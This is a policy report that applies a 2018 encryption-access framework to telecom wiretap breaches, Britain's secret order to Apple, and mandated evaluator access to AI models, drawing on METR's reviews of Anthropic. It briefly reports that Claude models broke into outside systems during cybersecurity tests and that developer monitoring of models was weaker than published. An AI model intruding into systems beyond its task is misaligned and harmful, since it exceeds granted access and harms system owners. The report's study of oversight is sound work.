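A 1994 wiretap law already requires U.S. phone carriers to provide law enforcement access, and a breach disclosed in 2024 showed that networks with such access can be compromised. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the FBI said in a joint statement that hackers linked to China had broken into several carriers. The hackers stole call records, got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. TechTarget identifies the group as Salt Typhoon and says the victims included AT&T and Verizon. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the group may have reached the systems carriers use to comply with those requests.

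This is good evidence that a capable foreign state will target such systems, or at least the data that passes through them, but weaker evidence of how much risk the access requirement added. The joint statement does not identify the wiretap systems as the hackers' way in, and carriers keep call records for their own reasons. The networks also had other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government received a warning four years before November 2026 that the security of the country's telecommunications networks was "perilous". Isolating the mandate's effect would require knowing what the same hackers would have taken from the same networks without it, so the committee's measurement problem remains even after a real failure. The episode also bears more on remote access to messages than on a phone-unlocking scheme that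 requires possession of the phone.

Britain's order to Apple tests other parts of the method. The committee had warned that police could lose the ability to get phone backups from cloud companies if vendors let users hold the keys. Apple later did this with Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' devices. The British government responded with a technical capability notice, a secret legal order requiring Apple to keep the ability to read that data. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature from British users.

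The first notice covered both American and British customers, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. The government dropped it under American pressure and issued another for British users only, which Apple challenged in July 2026. On 19 November, three judges confirmed in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. The judgment also covers claims by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). The hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027.

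The committee had described companies as choosing between obeying a country's law and giving up its market. Apple took a third option. Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (2026) says the company weakened security for British users rather than build a back door. Apple can now hand over data that it previously could not read, and law-abiding users have lost a protection against thieves and hackers. The first notice's reach also shows why the question about international effects matters, since an ally's mandate could have exposed Americans' data without any vote in Congress.

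The eight questions are less useful when the government keeps its demand secret. For almost two years the government refused to confirm that a notice existed, and its details are still not public, so outsiders can't assess how the required access would work or how well it is overseen. The government's statement after the ruling, which Martin quotes, does not mention the questions, but they help show what it leaves out. A spokesperson argued that judges already authorize searches of homes and cars and that strict safeguards apply, but did not address how much security British users lose or what Apple should do when a less scrupulous government demands the same access.

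### Research after 2018

Some later writers tried to make the dispute more specific. In *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, the cryptographer Mayank Varia (2018) thought a count of affected investigations, "whether that number is 1,000 or 8,000", didn't help in deciding what an access system should do. Varia wanted the police to specify whether they need stored data or live messages, whether they can wait several days, and whether access must reach data that a suspect encrypted before the investigation began. These questions improve on the committee's question about effectiveness because engineers can use the answers to design a system.

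Varia also listed guarantees a system should offer, including approval by more than one institution, a way to check afterwards that each use was lawful, and limits on total access. One way to limit access is to make every request expensive to carry out. The number of phones matters more to this approach than Varia acknowledges. At a hypothetical $10,000 a phone, opening 1,200 phones would cost $12 million a year and opening 7,775 almost $78 million. Varia's lists overlap with the eight questions but do not follow them. Varia judged every existing proposal too poorly vetted to deploy, and thought no design could fix the international effects.

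In September 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*. Its members included Susan Landau, who had served on the Academies' committee. The paper concentrated on data stored on phones and endorsed no particular design. It also set out its own list, made up of requirements rather than questions like the committee's. For example, the means of opening one phone must be useless for opening any other. A requirement like that can rule out a proposal, which "to what extent" questions rarely do.

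Monteiro raises a problem that would remain even if cryptographers built access that left everyone else's data as safe as before. Someone who objects to access only because it weakens security would then have no objection left. Monteiro doubts that opponents would give up, and points to their reaction when Apple proposed scanning users' devices for child abuse images, a plan it later abandoned. Monteiro argues that their objections make sense only if privacy is more than security, but the article does not define what more it is.

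Monteiro's account of the Clipper and "going dark" years discusses the Academies' 1996 study, not the 2018 one, but its argument applies to both halves of the 2018 committee's work. The eight questions partly allow for it, because they treat privacy separately from security, and one sub-question is whether surveillance could grow so much, even with proper authorization, that people become afraid to speak freely. The fundamental trade-off does not, because it is between security and investigations and leaves out any loss of privacy that doesn't affect security.

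## Applying the method to mandated access to AI models

No prominent AI policy document appears to name the 2018 study. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the research organization RAND, compares AI with encryption using the export controls of the 1990s, and cites the Academies' 1996 report but not the 2018 one. It calls American encryption policy a cautionary tale. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. The controls also left weak "export-grade" options in technical standards, and these were still causing security flaws in 2023.

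Vermeer concluded that policymakers should be wary of any rule that depends heavily on controlling copies of software or of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. That lesson concerns keeping a technology from spreading. The National Academies committee addressed a different problem, how to give an outsider access to something without giving everyone else access too. Its questions are most useful where AI policy raises the same problem.

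*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sets out a framework, with an AI-powered tool, for comparing hundreds of AI policies. The framework makes the value judgments behind each assessment explicit, whereas the 2018 committee left those judgments to the reader.

The International AI Safety Report is closer to the 2018 study in form. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The British government commissioned it and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. Like the 2018 study, it assesses evidence and does not recommend policies. Its evidence on risks and safeguards could help answer several of the eight questions, but it does not offer a list of questions for evaluating a particular bill.

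### Three disputes about access

People argue about at least three kinds of access to AI. Outside evaluators want to test models and see developers' records. Police want to read people's conversations with AI systems. Governments want a say in who may use the most powerful models, and a US order of June 2026 is part of that dispute.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to get a license before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company could not restrict access to US citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License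 to Model* (2026) reports that the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

This is much more like the encryption export controls of the 1990s than like exceptional access. Both policies limited who could have a product, and neither gave the government a way to read anything. But a foreign buyer of encryption software in the 1990s got a working copy, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers only sent prompts to its servers and received replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has exported anything.

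The difference also affects how well controls work. Anthropic had shut off both models by the day after the order, but no seller of encryption software could have shut off copies already abroad. Vermeer's warning therefore applies to weights that have left the developer's control, and much less to a model that runs only on the developer's servers. The order was still crude, since Americans lost access to the models too, for more than two weeks.

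### The proposal for embedded evaluators

The most prominent American proposal for evaluators' access comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He had called in September for evaluators with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

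Anthropic had asked for less in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. An evaluator working inside the company could also see things that are never included in a report.

The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). An obvious objection to a law proposed by a leading company is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape regulation to their own advantage. The eight questions can help establish whether such a law would favor large companies, though they cannot establish Amodei's motives.

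European regulators already have some of these powers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to check compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers when a need arises, but they do not put evaluators permanently inside a company.

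Mandated model access can mean three things in practice, and a law could require any combination of them:

- Evaluators can query a model by sending it prompts and studying the replies, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. They learn how the model behaves in the situations they think to try.
- They can inspect its internals, meaning the weights and the patterns of numbers the model produces as it runs. This might reveal something that the model's replies conceal.
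- They can read company records, such as transcripts of earlier tests, monitoring logs and unpublished risk reports. These show what the company knew and how well its safeguards worked.

### The eight questions put to evaluators' access

Neither the committee nor Amodei applied the eight questions to a mandate for access to AI models. This application is original to this report, and most of its evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, and its work with Anthropic.

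The best evidence on effectiveness concerns access to records. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested, which they could not have learned by querying the models.

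The withheld examples changed METR's view of one safeguard, but not of the overall risk. Jurkovic and colleagues still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The finding was useful because monitoring will matter more as models become more capable. But the reviewers were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Access can let evaluators correct a company's account without giving them enough evidence to produce a reliable one themselves.

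Sharing records can also help before an evaluator has read them, because a company that has to show its records to someone else has a reason to check that they are complete. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

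Wider access led to a sharper disagreement in November, after METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

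All of this happened without a mandate. Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A law should therefore be judged only by what it would add to voluntary access. It could reach companies that refuse, and stop a company from withdrawing when the findings become embarrassing. But a company that cooperates only because it must may be less forthcoming, so evaluators would probably learn less from it than METR learned from willing companies.

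The security risk depends almost entirely on which kind of access the law requires. Evaluators are themselves targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for querying public models, and that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A developer can cancel a stolen key but not a stolen copy of the weights. If five evaluators each held a copy and each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent per year, on top of the risk at the developer.

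Evaluators who work on the developer's own computers avoid most of that extra risk, because nobody has to make another copy of the weights. Embedding an evaluator, like requiring physical possession of a phone in a vendor unlock scheme, makes access much safer while interfering little with its purpose. An evaluator could still be corrupt or careless, but a company already faces that risk with every employee who has the same permissions. Lotz reported that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the protection of weights and the model's alignment.

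Privacy becomes a serious concern when evaluators read logs of ordinary use, which contain customers' conversations, but hardly arises when they query a model with their own prompts. Evaluators studying test transcripts rarely need those logs. Evaluators checking whether the company catches misuse may need them, and a law could then require the company to remove names and other identifying details first. "Employee-like access" might also expose employees' own messages, which would give them reason to write less candidly.

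Developers' main commercial worry is that evaluators' findings will help competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. A mandate for access therefore needs a separate rule on publication, because otherwise almost nobody except the evaluators will learn from it.

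The objection about regulatory capture is strongest on commerce and costs. If an evaluation costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 10 percent at one with $100 million. A law without an exemption for small developers would favor large ones. An exemption would work better here than in a phone mandate, because a developer that outgrows it can give evaluators access without redesigning its model, provided it has kept adequate records.

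Who pays also affects what evaluators conclude, because a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer and would create a system for rating and assigning them. In its critique of another framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the simpler possibility of using government assessors, who could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, since there are only about five leading developers.

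Existing American law leaves room for a mandate. Anthropic's June framework would go beyond California and New York law by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Conflict with other government policies is a bigger difficulty. Under the June export order, a foreign evaluator would presumably have needed a license to use the models, as Anthropic's foreign employees did. If Congress mandated access for evaluators, it would have to ensure that the Commerce Department could not shut out some of the best qualified ones.

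The committee had expected an American phone mandate to encourage similar demands elsewhere. The EU acted first on AI, but an American law would still make it harder to object when an authoritarian government demands the same access. There is little danger in a precedent that lets a supervised evaluator read records on the company's premises, but much more in one that requires companies to hand over weights. An American mandate would also not cover foreign developers who do no business in the United States. If those developers publish a model's weights, outsiders can query and inspect the model, but they cannot read the company's records.

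The terms of METR's reviews are a useful model for oversight. In October Anthropic could veto or redact the review of its misalignment argument, though it redacted nothing. For the two November documents, Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. A statute could require that disclosure. Somebody would also have to check the evaluators, perhaps by testing whether they find a known flaw in a model.

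Oversight also depends on what happens after a bad finding. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if the evaluators missed a deadline. Even excellent access might change nothing if the evaluator is understaffed, since, as the Institute pointed out, such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

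### How far the analogy with encryption holds

To read end-to-end encrypted messages, a government must get someone to change the product for all its users. An AI developer, by contrast, already holds its model and records, so giving an evaluator access means sharing them with one more party, without changing the model customers use.

This makes the committee's fundamental trade-off weaker for AI. Exceptional access always adds a way into data that would otherwise have none. An evaluator with access to a model might leak something, but might also uncover a weakness that the developer then repairs, so the access could improve security overall. The fourth break-in by a Claude model suggests how, since Anthropic found it while preparing to share transcripts. Legislators who assume that access to models must reduce security because access to encrypted phones does would be applying the committee's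 conclusion to a case it did not cover.

The parallel with encryption is better for copied weights. A thief who has them can run the model indefinitely and try to train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights, much as a vendor cannot take back a leaked master key. But a master key exposes phone owners' private data, while stolen weights mainly give the thief a capability to use against anyone. Both lose value over time, as owners replace their phones and developers release better models. Vermeer thought the national security risks from spreading AI were probably larger than those from spreading encryption, which is a reason to demand more protection for weights than for most commercial secrets.

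People's conversations with AI systems are the closest parallel to the messages at issue in the encryption debate. For most services today, the company can read what its users type, so investigators can use a court order to request it, as they could with messages before end-to-end encryption. These services don't need to build exceptional access. The dispute over exceptional access would return if providers gave up the ability to read the conversations.

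An AI assistant that summarizes an encrypted chat needs the plaintext. If the assistant runs on the user's phone, the plaintext stays there. If it runs on a company's servers, the message loses the protection of end-to-end encryption unless the servers are built to keep the company from reading it. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Meta announced one for WhatsApp, Private Processing, in 2025. A government could order a company to keep a readable copy of everything its assistant processes. That would be exceptional access as the committee uses the term, and the report's eight questions would apply almost unchanged.

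Several answers would be similar to those for phones. Careful suspects would switch the assistant off, so the order would work mainly against people who keep the default settings. The stored copies would attract thieves. But the loss of privacy would affect more people, because one person's assistant also reads messages from friends who never agreed to use it.

A government could also gain access without a key or a stored copy by requiring an assistant to look for certain content as it reads and report what it finds. The encryption would remain intact, and if the reports were accurate and went only to the police, nobody else's data need be less secure. Opponents would still object, as they did to Apple's plan to scan users' devices. Monteiro's argument that privacy is more than security therefore matters even more here than it did for phones, and a legislator would have to rely on the committee's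 third question, about privacy and civil liberties, rather than its second, about security.
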